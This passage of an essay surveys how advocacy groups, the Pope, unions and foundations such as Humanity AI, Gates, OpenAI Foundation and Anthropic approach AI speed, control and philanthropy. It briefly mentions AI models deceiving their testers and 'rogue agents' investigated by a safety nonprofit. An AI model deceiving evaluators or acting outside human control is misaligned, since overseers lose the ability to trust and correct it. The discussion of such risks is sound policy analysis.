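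AlgorithmWatch's projects include methods for assessing a system's effect on fundamental rights, studies of chatbots' errors about elections in Germany and Switzerland, and investigations of data centres and the people who train AI. None of the projects the paper lists deals with systems that escape human control. For the distant future, AlgorithmWatch plans to leave behind "institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives".

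A regulator that can demand a company's records about a biased hiring tool could use the same power on a model that deceives its testers. But the regulator would also need staff who could recognise the deception, and much of that expertise comes from research that the paper considers overfunded. The paper's plan also assumes that there is time to build the institutions, which was easier to believe in September 2025 than in December 2026, after a year of very fast progress.

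The paper also suggests that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, because it threatens their profits only if AI gets out of control, and by then profits wouldn't matter. That may explain why companies are willing to fund alignment research. But this argument, like Bernholz's similar charge, doesn't fit people who want a ban on training larger models, since a ban would immediately cost the companies money.

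Loi and colleagues conclude that near-term and long-term work will stay "structurally at odds" until longtermists change their methods. That may be true of strict longtermists, but many people, like RobertM, came to fear extinction without relying on the longtermist calculation, and AlgorithmWatch has no obvious disagreement in principle with them. They still disagree about how likely the danger is, but evidence could change that.

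### The AI Now Institute's fight about power

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, would rather avoid the argument about the future. Its *Artificial Power*, published in June 2025, says that people waste effort on whether ChatGPT is useful when they should be asking whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. It argues that a few companies control the data, computing power and routes to customers that large AI models require, so new firms have to rent from them or take their investment. OpenAI depended on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google.

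Parts of the report are out of date. It said that no profitable uses of AI existed or were "even on the horizon", and it treated false answers from chatbots as a flaw that could not be fixed. But its main argument doesn't depend on either claim, and it says its warning holds "whether or not the technology even works well". A faulty system can wrongly refuse someone unemployment benefit, and the mistake can be very hard to appeal, while a system that works well gives its owners even more power.

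The AI Now Institute's report chapter *The AGI Mythology* argues that warnings of extinction present flawed AI systems as all-powerful, which encourages investment and adoption. It says the warnings also support the idea that the United States must keep dangerous tools from China, which leads to stricter export controls. It adds that they encourage a debate around "the two poles of accelerationism and deceleration" and leave little room for a broader discussion of AI and society.

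The most interesting point is about export controls, a policy that people who fear extinction may have helped bring about. It's hard to tell how much they contributed, since a government that wants a military advantage over China would want export controls anyway. The complaint about the two poles is well founded, but too much of the blame in it falls on one side. Accelerationists named the movement, chose the insults and put trust-and-safety workers on their list of enemies.

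The AI Now Institute remained critical of extinction arguments in late 2026. According to its news page, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, told a reporter in November that there were real concerns about AI safety as well as "unsubstantiated extinction claims". Khlaaf pointed to risk assessment, an established field with its own standards and methods, for answers.

The AI Now Institute also criticises people whom outsiders would count as its allies. In *A Roadmap for Action*, another chapter of the 2025 report, it complains that the best-known accounts of AI's dangers concern "technically framed bias or existential risks", and that both are often remote from people's material lives. It would rather campaign about wages, prices and electricity bills. So people in Kubzansky's third camp, who work on present harms, disagree about whether to start with biased software.

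The AI Now Institute's *Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies* proposes that states and the federal government ban AI outright for predictive policing, scoring people on their social behaviour, denying health insurance claims, replacing public school teachers and all military purposes, among other uses. It would also stop companies from using surveillance data to set prices or wages. Most of these bans would apply to systems that already exist, so they wouldn't directly slow work on the next large model.

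In April 2026 the AI Now Institute released a roadmap of policies for states and cities to "Stop Rampant AI Data Center Expansion". It mentions communities in Chile and the Netherlands whose protests led to a pause in construction, and an Indiana group, Citizens Action Coalition, that called for a moratorium on new data centres for the largest cloud companies. These groups were mainly concerned about water, land and the cost of power. If such campaigns spread, AI companies would have less computing power and might advance more slowly, though that probably wasn't most protesters' aim.

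### People who work with AI

AI Now calls organising workers "the clearest path" to protecting the public. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, has a narrower aim. Its Workers First Initiative on AI, a set of principles published in October 2025, calls for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, better training, and a say for workers in how researchers develop the technology. In the principles, the federation takes no position on human extinction or on how soon the next model should come out.

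The federation can work with AI companies on those terms. In December 2023 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that included training for union leaders and an agreement on neutrality when workers try to organise. This is a sensible deal for a union that expects employers to adopt AI anyway. Someone who believed Microsoft was helping to build a machine that might kill everyone would be unlikely to accept it, as would someone who saw Microsoft's power as the whole problem.

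In May 2024, 97 people in Kenya who label data, moderate content and do other work for AI systems wrote an open letter to President Biden, shortly before he hosted Kenya's president in Washington. They said that American technology companies were undermining Kenya's labour laws and courts, and that their own working conditions amounted to modern-day slavery. Some of them had labelled text and images, often disturbing ones, to train tools such as ChatGPT. They wanted the companies to be held accountable for abuses and to stop obstructing unions, and any trade deal between the two countries to protect workers.

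The letter shows how little the debate over the speed of AI development can mean to some of the people most affected. Faster development might bring these workers more jobs on the same terms, and a pause might leave them without any, but neither would give them a union. The letter doesn't represent opinion across Africa, let alone in Asia and Latin America, where governments and charities often want more AI and better access to it.

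### Pope Leo XIV

The Catholic Church has given AI more attention than any other religious body. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a letter of formal teaching, to the subject. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* (Leo XIV, 2026, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*). In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII defended workers' rights in response to the Industrial Revolution, so the date suggests that Leo XIV also sees AI as a question about labour and capital.

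Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reports that the Pope's encyclical compares the AI race to the Tower of Babel, an achievement that could concentrate power, weaken truth and reduce people to data points. AI Now could agree with much of that list. But the Pope also worries about whether humans can control AI. When he presented the encyclical, he recalled "very troubling voices" in the industry who had warned him of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance, according to the St. Louis Review's *Vatican news*. He had come to believe that AI "needs to be disarmed".

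"Disarmed" is hard to place on a scale from faster to slower, because a country can disarm without closing its laboratories. But the word makes the Pope sound more like the people who fear catastrophe than like a union negotiator.

In October, Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject when he addressed AI scientists at the Vatican. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he warned against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, and wanted people to keep control of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. AFP reported that he wanted the people who develop AI agents to be clearly responsible for what the agents do. That puts him closer to ethics researchers, who tend to hold developers responsible, than to safety researchers who see developers as trapped in a race.

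Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that the Pope considered the "most urgent" task to be finding international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice. Many secular campaigners would agree, but they share his difficulty that no such institution yet has power over AI companies.

People who fear that AI could cause human extinction have welcomed the Pope's interest in it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" on AI, as reported in Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*. This praise did not require Tegmark to adopt the Pope's views on labour, or the Pope to adopt Tegmark's on extinction.

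### PauseAI and the Cosmos Institute

Two organisations answer the speed question directly and give opposite answers. PauseAI, a campaign group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems. The pause would last until developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI also proposes an international agency to supervise these systems, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

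Despite the group's name, PauseAI's proposed treaty would leave narrow AI tools alone, such as software that helps doctors read scans. PauseAI also warns about lost jobs and disinformation, so its supporters don't have to choose between present and future harms. But the treaty is based on the fear of losing control of AI, so it wouldn't cover a small, cheap program that unfairly denied people benefits.

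Rights groups were asking governments to stop particular kinds of AI well before PauseAI existed. ARTICLE 19 (2024), which campaigns for free expression, describes civil society's demands for bans on facial recognition and on remote biometric identification at borders. It notes that others have focused on a moratorium instead of a permanent ban. These campaigners share some of PauseAI's vocabulary, but most want to stop specific uses of AI, while PauseAI wants to stop the training of a kind of system that may have thousands of uses.

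The Cosmos Institute, which Brendan McCord founded after selling two AI start-ups for $400 million, proposes a different "third way". In its 2024 launch announcement, it called a pause in AI development "not only impossible in an open society but also unwise", and asked readers to imagine what would have been lost if humanity had paused before Darwin or Einstein.

The comparison with Darwin and Einstein is weak. A pause on training the largest models would not stop biologists and physicists from thinking, and Darwin's theory could not act on its own. Einstein is also an odd choice because governments have spent decades restricting the weapons that his physics helped to explain. The Cosmos Institute's distrust of the authorities that would enforce a pause is a better argument. In its earlier essay, the institute warns that fear of superintelligence could lead to a world-state or some other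 authoritarian means of directing technology. PauseAI's treaty is far from a world-state, but somebody would need the power to inspect data centres in every major country, and the treaty's supporters have to explain who would restrain the inspectors.

Cosmos is most afraid that people will stop thinking for themselves. It imagines AI as an "autocomplete for life", and worries that a personalised assistant could become a seemingly neutral judge of every question, making people less willing to form their own opinions. Its remedies are philosophical education, fellowships for technologists, small grants and a laboratory at Oxford that turns ideas about human flourishing into open-source software. It prefers bottom-up experiments to central design.

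That is a real danger, which most of the other organisations neglect and a slower schedule wouldn't remove. But Cosmos is closer to the accelerationists than to the people who fear extinction. According to the essay, it shares accelerationism's optimism "in key respects". It sympathises with people who fear extinction but doesn't support any policy to restrain AI companies. RobertM, one of those people, complained chiefly that McCord had treated their position as a mood and hadn't engaged with their reasons for expecting disaster.

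### The seven positions side by side

A blank cell in the table means that the organisation's document takes no position on the question.

| Organisation | Main danger | Extinction risk | Slow development? | Uses to ban or widen | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch | Unaccountable power and violations of rights | Takes long-term risks seriously, but thinks AGI gets too much attention | | | Parliaments, workplaces and affected communities |
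| AI Now Institute | A few companies' power over the economy and public life | Considers claims of extinction unsubstantiated | Would stop the rapid growth of data centres | Ban predictive policing, social scoring, military AI and others | The public, through strict laws and organised labour |
| AFL-CIO | Harm to jobs, rights and bargaining power | | | Limit harmful uses at work | Workers, through their unions, along with legislators |
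| Kenyan AI workers | Exploitation of the people who train AI | | | | Workers' unions and Kenya's own courts and legislators |
| Leo XIV | Concentrated power, weakened truth, people treated as data | Warns of weapons beyond human control | Wants AI "disarmed" | Keep decisions on life, freedom and force in human hands | Humans, with the help of international institutions |
| PauseAI | Loss of control over very capable AI | The main reason for its campaign | Yes, for the most powerful general systems | Allow narrow tools | Governments, through a treaty and an international agency |
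| Cosmos Institute | Loss of independent thought | Shares some of the concern, but not the focus | No | Widen AI that encourages inquiry and spreads power | Individuals and voluntary communities |

Every organisation in the table has an answer in the last column, on control, but only PauseAI and Cosmos have a straightforward one in the column on speed. The seven organisations were picked for variety, so the table doesn't show how common each view is. But groups outside the table also raise the question of control. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* describes the supposed urgency of the AI race as hype that would replace "democratic control with investor prerogatives". The Federation of American Scientists' *SOURCE CODE* says people are often concerned about whether anyone should use the technology at all, and turns to government purchasing rules and public consultation to address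 this.

A journalist who asks each group whether AI should go faster or slower will miss most of this. The resulting article could quote all seven accurately and still give readers the impression that the AFL-CIO has little to say. A foundation that used the same question to list possible grantees would have the same problem.

These groups agree that power matters but disagree about who should have it. AlgorithmWatch wants parliaments and affected communities to govern AI, the AFL-CIO wants a seat at the bargaining table, and the Pope and PauseAI both look to international institutions. Cosmos sees top-down rules as part of the problem. Its launch announcement lists "pushes for a particular vision of fairness" among the causes of governance that can erode freedom, so Cosmos would probably regard some of AlgorithmWatch's work as a threat.

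The groups that offer an alternative to the two camps would therefore give a foundation conflicting advice. Suppose it could help pay for a large AI model under public ownership. Okolo's editorial in *Science* would support the idea in principle, and Mozilla would probably support it if the model were open-source. AI Now would be suspicious, since *Artificial Power* says that technology companies have used claims of "public-interest AI" to attract taxpayers' money, with no clear benefit to anyone else. Cosmos might like the open software but worry about the public authority in charge of it. A foundation that knew only that these groups favoured a "third way" would know what they reject, but very little about whether to make the grant.

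The two-camp picture describes PauseAI well, since PauseAI fears extinction and for that reason campaigns mainly for a pause in AI development. It also roughly fits Cosmos's policy views, since Cosmos opposes a pause and dislikes central regulation, but calling Cosmos accelerationist would leave out its worry that technology might make people less free. None of the seven organisations wants AI to develop as fast as possible. People who do may have less need of a charity, because they can start a company or invest in one.

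Speed would also matter more if legislators put it to a vote. AI Now, Citizens Action Coalition and PauseAI could all find reasons to support a moratorium on large data centres, and a lobbyist counting votes could fairly group them together. They might disagree on the next bill. AI Now would want to ban predictive policing software that runs on an ordinary office computer, while PauseAI's proposed treaty would not stop a police force from buying it.

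## Foundations that fund both the use and the restraint of AI

A foundation can pay one group to build an AI tool and another to keep a different tool out of workplaces. The clearest example of a funder doing both is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. The MacArthur Foundation announced at the coalition's launch in October 2025 that members would spend $500 million over five years so that people have "a stake in the future" of AI.

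Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard had all joined the 2023 pledge. The newcomers were the Doris Duke Foundation, the Lumina Foundation, the Mellon Foundation and the Siegel Family Endowment. Mellon is a major funder of the humanities and Lumina of higher education, which may explain why the coalition's issue areas include education and culture as well as democracy, labour and security. The founders' examples of security issues were driverless cars and automated decisions about credit, rather than extinction risk.

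The $500 million combines grants that each foundation makes on its own with a smaller pooled fund. The pooled fund awarded its first $8 million in May 2026 and set aside $10 million for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Together these are less than 4% of the total. The foundations' own grants include $10 million from the MacArthur Foundation, with $2 million each for the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics. As with the 2023 pledge, it is hard to tell how much of this money the foundations would have spent anyway.

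The first pooled grants went to organisations that disagree with one another. The AI Now Institute, which wants governments to ban several uses of AI, received $500,000. So did Partnership on AI, which brings companies, academics and charities together to work out solutions they can all accept. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a programme of public discussions in libraries about how communities can direct the use of AI.

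Funding groups that disagree can be wasteful. If Partnership on AI helped companies write a voluntary standard, and legislators then saw less need for the ban that AI Now wanted, one group would have undone some of the other's work. But this is a risk for particular bills, and the two groups mostly work on different things.

### Govern, build or challenge

Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), announced on 10 September, explicitly covers both the use and the restraint of AI. It invites projects in education, labour or culture that take one of three approaches.

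Some applicants will try to govern AI. Teachers might convene an assembly to write guidelines for its use in schools, or workers might organise for enforceable workplace standards. Others will build it, by collecting data with people's consent, auditing systems to see whether they work as intended, or testing how well they serve communities that developers have overlooked. Applicants can also challenge AI that a community does not want. A coalition of workers might fight their employer's AI surveillance, or artists might use their work to question what the industry says about its products.

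The same people could try all three. Warehouse workers might negotiate rules for the software that assigns their shifts, build a tool to check whether it assigns them fairly, and campaign to remove the cameras that time their breaks. They would support one system and oppose another without having to take a position on how soon the next large model should appear.

Humanity AI will not fund projects that mainly promote particular AI tools, teach people to use them, or do research without community action. It will consider AI products only if they are designed with the communities they serve, and where a project relies on AI models, it gives priority to open ones. But a project does not have to involve AI. Beth Goldberg, the coalition's executive director, said in the announcement from Humanity AI (2026) that the coalition wanted to see what a better future looks like, "with AI or without it".

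The sums are small for such a broad invitation. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million and can last up to three years, so $10 million would pay for ten of the largest or about 130 of the smallest. A local campaign can do a lot with $150,000, but training a competitive AI model costs far more than the whole fund, so the builders will mostly have to adapt models that others have trained. Communities can decide how to use an open model, but they will have had little influence over how it was built.

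### What Palfrey's argument leaves open

John Palfrey, the MacArthur Foundation's president, made the case for this kind of funding in his essay on the AI arms race. He writes that people often think AI policy must either support innovation and competitiveness or protect other interests such as security, jobs and equity. He thinks this is a mistake, and that everyone could have "at least a proportion" of each.

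His binary differs a little from the one in the headlines because extinction isn't one of its poles, and the "other interests" are a mixed group that can conflict with one another. He mainly criticizes the idea of a race, in which the question becomes who can win first and any delay looks like defeat. When Humanity AI launched, he told the Associated Press, in a story carried by MarketBeat, that starting from young people's opportunities is "a very different orientation" from asking how to make language models "the biggest and fastest".

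Palfrey is right that the choice is rarely all or nothing. A country can have a successful AI industry and a law against biased lending software. But the phrase "at least a proportion" implies trade-offs, and Palfrey does not explain in the essay how to make them. Suppose a public clinic has ten interpreters, and translation software would let it see twice as many patients while employing only three of them. Keeping either three or nine interpreters would satisfy Palfrey's principle, because both preserve a proportion of the jobs, but the results would be very different for the interpreters and for the patients still waiting.

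Humanity AI goes further than the essay by saying, in the labour section of its programme, that AI should enhance workers and not replace them. That gives the interpreters a strong claim to the coalition's support. But it doesn't settle what the clinic should do about the patients, and an organisation representing the patients might reasonably apply to the same fund.

Preferring open models also means taking a side. Communities can inspect and adapt an open model without asking a company's permission, but nobody can recall one that proves dangerous. For a small tool that helps librarians, the danger is slight and the preference seems sensible. For the most capable models, a funder would have to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for public control, and rejecting "accelerate versus existential dread" as a false choice doesn't help with that decision.

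Palfrey's answer would probably be international cooperation. He points to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which he says grew out of philanthropic and government support, and to the AI principles that the G20 countries adopted in 2019. Both are good examples of governments agreeing on facts and principles, but they are less encouraging as examples of restraint, because the climate panel has no power to cut the emissions it reports on.

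He also argues that American foundations must make a conscious effort to fund work abroad. Humanity AI's open call is only for projects in the United States, so MacArthur pursues that aim through other initiatives. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, MacArthur joined governments, technology companies and other funders to launch Current AI, a $400 million foundation for public interest AI. Current AI is another hybrid in Bernholz's sense, and the $400 million includes more than charitable money.

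### The Gates Foundation wants faster use

The Gates Foundation focuses much more on the use of AI. In September 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years, an annual rate about five times Humanity AI's average. allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) reports that 40% will go to education, 40% to health, 10% to farming, and 10% to basic resources such as data in neglected languages.

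The projects are practical. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*, describes a tool that helps teachers rework their lessons around what a class has understood least, another that checks clinicians' reports for symptoms they may have overlooked, and an app that advises farmers on weather, pests and fertiliser.

Bill Gates, who chairs the foundation, justifies the spending as a response to a market failure. Companies build first for customers who can pay, so without other money the best tools will reach poor people last. Gates's argument for philanthropy is stronger than Andreessen's 50:1 argument against it, because Gates addresses who receives the gains. Language is the clearest example of this market failure. English sources supplied over 90% of the training data for early large language models, and the foundation warned that when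 a pregnant woman in Malawi says her water has broken, a model could misinterpret this as saying she has thrown away water.

An AI tool that recognises malaria is of little use in a clinic that has run out of malaria drugs. Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, told GeekWire that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

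A week after the pledge, the foundation announced a coalition of 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to improve AI in underrepresented languages. Several heads of AI companies had just called for slower development of advanced models, but Suzman said the language work must continue "full speed ahead" (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*). In the same interview, he said governments must regulate AI's effects on cybersecurity and on children's development.

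Gates had gone further in August. He told Axios (*Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, 2026) that on the current course there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome". In an essay, he wrote that he would likely support a credible plan to slow AI advances worldwide, though he didn't expect one. He also wanted new national institutions and an international body that would borrow from nuclear inspections and aviation regulation. TechCentral.ie (2026) predicted that the essay would annoy people in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration who blame "doomer" attitudes for AI's bad reputation. Three weeks later his foundation made its billion-dollar pledge, which would have surprised anyone who had labelled him a doomer.

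The Gates Foundation pays for much less restraint of AI than Gates himself advocates. Pollard describes it as focused more on spreading AI's benefits than on funding safeguards. It does support some checks on the tools it promotes. Its *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) describes research led by the countries concerned on how to use AI in health care. But this research tests whether a medical tool works safely, and the larger job of controlling AI falls to governments.

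Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of work on extinction risk, started with restraint and now also seeks to fund work on AI's potential benefits. In 2026 it invited applications for $10 million to $30 million in grants to improve health and incomes in a world that AI may transform, according to fundsforNGOs' *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026). That is much less than the Gates pledge, but some of its aims are the same.

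### Why this need not be a contradiction

Suzman's position makes sense once we separate frontier development from deployment. Frontier development means training models that can do more than any existing model, while deployment means putting models to use, including older ones. A government could halt frontier development and still encourage deployment.

Suzman said that "even if AI was frozen right now", the foundation would want to build the language datasets and use them with existing tools, though he added that he was not calling for a freeze. A nurse in rural Malawi may have had no benefit from the last three generations of models because none of them worked well in her patients' language, and a fourth won't necessarily help her if nobody has recorded that language.

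Stricter rules can also apply to deployment, where they can slow the uses a funder wants. If a health ministry requires a clinical trial before nurses may use a diagnostic tool, some patients will have to wait. That delay can be worthwhile when a wrong answer could kill somebody. Advice on when to plant maize probably needs a lighter check, since a farmer can compare it with what the neighbours are doing. A funder can consistently want the maize advice this year and the diagnostic tool after a trial.

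The separation works less well for some of the foundation's other aims. Part of the health money is for discovering drugs and vaccines, where a more capable model might help a great deal, so a freeze on frontier development could hold that work back. Anthropic's Elizabeth Kelly admitted that the company's products "lag in many African languages", and companies may well use the new datasets to train their next models. The language work would then benefit from frontier development, even if it doesn't depend on it.

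The more serious problem is that some dangers come from what a model can do, whoever is using it. Gates, in *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, gives the example of a model that can find software flaws, which a company could fix or a criminal could exploit. He writes that "we haven't been able to separate those abilities from benign usage". Deployment rules make it possible to punish the criminal after an attack, but preventing the attack may require controlling who gets the model, or whether a company trains it at all.

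Gates runs into the same difficulty with his proposed tax on robots and on AI tokens, the units companies use to measure how much text a model handles. He wants the tax to spare purely beneficial uses, such as making medicine and education cheaper. But a tutoring company and a fraudster may rent the same model, and the tax office would have to find out what each used it for. He seems aware of the tension, since he writes that he wishes the benefits could come quickly and the problems late, but that they are arriving together.

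The foundation's choice of partners is also a concern. OpenAI committed $50 million alongside it to train health workers in Rwanda. A Quartz report reposted by Currier describes a four-year, $200 million partnership with Anthropic, which contributes Claude usage credits and help from its technical staff. Such projects give the companies users and a good reputation, and Gates acknowledges a "potential bias" from his own financial ties to the industry. But the projects probably do very little to speed up frontier development. Suzman called the foundation's spending a "tiny proportion" of what technology companies spend on commercial products.

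### Inclusion and jobs

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which concentrates on AI and data for public purposes, starts by asking who takes part. Its president, Vilas Dhar, was the guest on Brookings' *Who decides the future of AI?* (2026), a podcast episode about "creating an inclusive AI future and funding AI for all". That aim would fit the Gates Foundation's language work and much of what Humanity AI funds. It is less clear what the aim means for a town that wants no AI in its schools, and Goldberg's phrase "with AI or without it" leaves more room for such a refusal.

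Other foundations are paying to soften the effects of AI on work. On 26 October 2026, more than 20 of them launched All In for Jobs, which aims to raise $1 billion and connect 500,000 Americans to good jobs. The Rockefeller Foundation's *All In for Jobs Aims To Mobilize $1 Billion* (2026) says the partners had already committed over $800 million and would work with up to 250 communities over five years.

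Not all of this should be counted as money for AI. A community can qualify because its residents face new job losses from AI and automation, or because they lost jobs in recent decades, many of them to factory closures and foreign competition. The partners had not yet chosen the communities at the launch, so it was not known how many would qualify because of AI. The partners plan to remove three practical barriers that people can face however they lost their jobs: a lack of affordable childcare, transport that doesn't reach the workplace, and training that doesn't lead to a job.

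This makes All In for Jobs a fairly safe investment for foundations that disagree about AI. Some of the communities have needed help since the 1990s, and all of them will need it badly if AI destroys millions of jobs. Adding the whole $1 billion to Humanity AI's $500 million would triple the apparent sum for shaping AI, but that total could mislead foundations because much of the extra money might be spent on buses and nurseries.

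RAISE US, a nonprofit that started in June 2026 with more than $500 million, works more directly on AI. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that it will test new forms of training and incentives to help workers change careers as AI automates their jobs. A Democrat and a Republican founded it, and its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. These companies presumably do not want to slow AI down to save jobs, but they have accepted that workers may need help.

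### Choosing between two grants

Suppose a foundation has $5 million and two applicants. One is a coalition of warehouse workers who want enforceable limits on software that monitors them and sets their pace. The other is a team that tests whether new AI models can carry out serious cyberattacks. The figures that follow are invented to show which ones matter.

The coalition represents 50,000 workers and has a 20% chance of success. The limits would last five years and be worth $1,000 a year to each worker, in better health and fewer unfair dismissals. The expected benefit is therefore 50,000 × $5,000 × 0.2, or $50 million.

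The testers have a 10% chance of finding a dangerous ability that the developer would have missed. If they find one, there is a 30% chance that the developer fixes it because of their report. Without the fix, there would be a 50% chance of an attack that costs the public $5 billion. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × $5 billion, or $75 million.

So the testers win, but not by enough to survive a change in one assumption.

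| What changes | Workers' campaign | Model testing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 million | $75 million |
| Developers fix 10% of the problems that testers find, not 30% | $50 million | $25 million |
| There is an 80% chance that another funder would pay for the testing anyway | $50 million | $15 million |
| Trustees count each dollar of benefit to the workers double, because they are poorly paid | $100 million | $75 million |

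The foundation can investigate the first two changes. It could ask the testers how developers responded to their earlier reports, and whether any law requires developers to act on them. If no law does, a grant to a group campaigning for one might be worth more than funding either application.

The foundation should also find out who else would pay. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Much more such money may follow once AI companies go public. That makes the third row of the table plausible, but money that arrives in two years won't help test a model that comes out in the spring.

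The workers have fewer funders to approach. Humanity AI might like their project, but its open call offers at most $1 million per grant. RAISE US has plenty of money, but the money is for retraining, and because Amazon is a partner, RAISE US seems unlikely to fund a campaign against monitoring in warehouses. The testers would also struggle to get a grant through Humanity AI's open call, since it excludes projects that are mainly research.

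The last row depends on values, so investigation can't settle it. Economists and charities commonly count a poor person's dollar double, but trustees can reasonably choose a different weight. Trustees may also differ about risk, since on these figures the testers have a 97% chance of changing nothing, compared with 80% for the workers. Some would accept a smaller expected benefit for a better chance of achieving something. Others would say that having a voice at work is valuable in itself, which the $1,000 figure doesn't include.

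A trustee who fears extinction might object that the table leaves out the most important benefit of testing. If the team's methods could also help prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone, the right-hand column could be far larger, though nobody can say by how much. The trustees should still discuss this benefit because it could outweigh everything else in the table.

The foundation could also split the money. That would make sense if each group's first million did more good than its fifth. For instance, the coalition might be able to hire its organisers and a lawyer for $1 million and have only vague plans for the rest.

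The two-camp framing contributes little to any of this. It has no place for the warehouse workers or the law clinic that helps people wrongly denied benefits. It doesn't help estimate any of the numbers except, perhaps, the chance that someone else will pay. A programme officer who knows that the testers belong to the extinction camp might think to call Coefficient Giving, but could also get that idea from the team's list of past funders.

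## Charitable fortunes made from AI companies

Charities that work on AI may soon have far more money, most of which would come from shares in AI companies. A better model can increase a company's sales, which tends to raise the value of its shares. A charity that owns some of those shares then has more to give away, and some of that money may fund work on the risks of the company's next model.

Anthropic's founders were interested in charity long before they had much to donate. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) recounts how Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, then doctoral students, shared a car to a fellowship event and talked about how to find the charities that do the most good. Kaplan later joked that they had "so much largesse to, sort of, disperse". In the first half of 2026 their company took in $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion in the same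 period of 2025, and in November it went public.

Someone who fears AI could see these fortunes as a reason to join an AI company, since people who stayed away have no shares to donate. It is a good reason only if the grants reduce the danger by more than the company's work adds to it, and the size of the fortune doesn't show whether they do.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity whose directors dismissed Altman in 2023, now owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, put the stake at about $130 billion in October, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. In July, Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, had used rough figures that imply about $200 billion. OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so there is no daily price to check either number against.

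The OpenAI Foundation lists three programmes on its website. One uses AI to find better diagnostics, treatments and cures, another funds technical methods to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks, and the third helps communities and charities benefit from AI. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on how to keep advanced AI under human control, joined the foundation's board.

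The People-First AI Fund, part of the third programme, announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits on 1 October 2026, after a first round of the same size in 2025. The average grant is about $307,000. According to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the money is unrestricted, and recipients may choose any company's AI tools or none. Most are local organisations that provide services, run arts programmes or report the news.

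Their projects are modest and practical. JustFix, in New York, is exploring tools that would help tenants understand their rent records and deal with eviction. Nashville Jazz Workshop wants to make its concert archive searchable. The Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina has used AI for back-office work while helping schools claim public money for mental health services. Its partner schools doubled their revenue from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, a law clinic in California, is testing AI tools for taking on clients and producing material in several languages.

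These grants matter a good deal to a small charity but are tiny relative to the foundation's wealth. On Olson's valuation, $50 million is about 0.04% of what the foundation owns. The foundation had also promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, which is less than 1% of its stake.

### Anthropic's fund, its staff and its founders

Anthropic's charitable money comes in three parts. One is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company announced in October 2026 and gave 846.8 million shares. That was 5% of the company on a fully diluted basis, which also counts shares that employees and others have a right to receive. Anthropic then issued about 1.4 billion new shares in November (Anthropic, 2026), so the fund now holds closer to 4.6%.

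The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not an independent charity. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that this form makes it easier to switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. It gives job losses from AI, rather than extinction, as an example of a problem the fund might tackle. Anthropic has not said when the fund will start paying out.

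Anthropic also promised that nobody will use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. The promise doesn't cover the company itself, which has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

Employees are the second source. About half have pledged shares to charity, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that, at $95 a share, the pledges are worth $23 billion and the company's match $53 billion. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match, which Weinberg discusses in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

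The founders' money is the largest and least certain part. All seven have promised to give away 80% of their shares in Anthropic, but the company's filing for the share sale describes these promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided who will get the money or when. Amodei says he plans to give his away because extreme concentration of wealth could "break society".

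Anthropic's founders can give away their wealth without losing much power. A company that they jointly own will cast 50.1% of the votes on most questions put to shareholders. According to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), a founder who keeps just 2% of their original shares still has a say in those votes. A separate trust can appoint most of the board, so the founders' control is not complete.

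### What the stakes are worth

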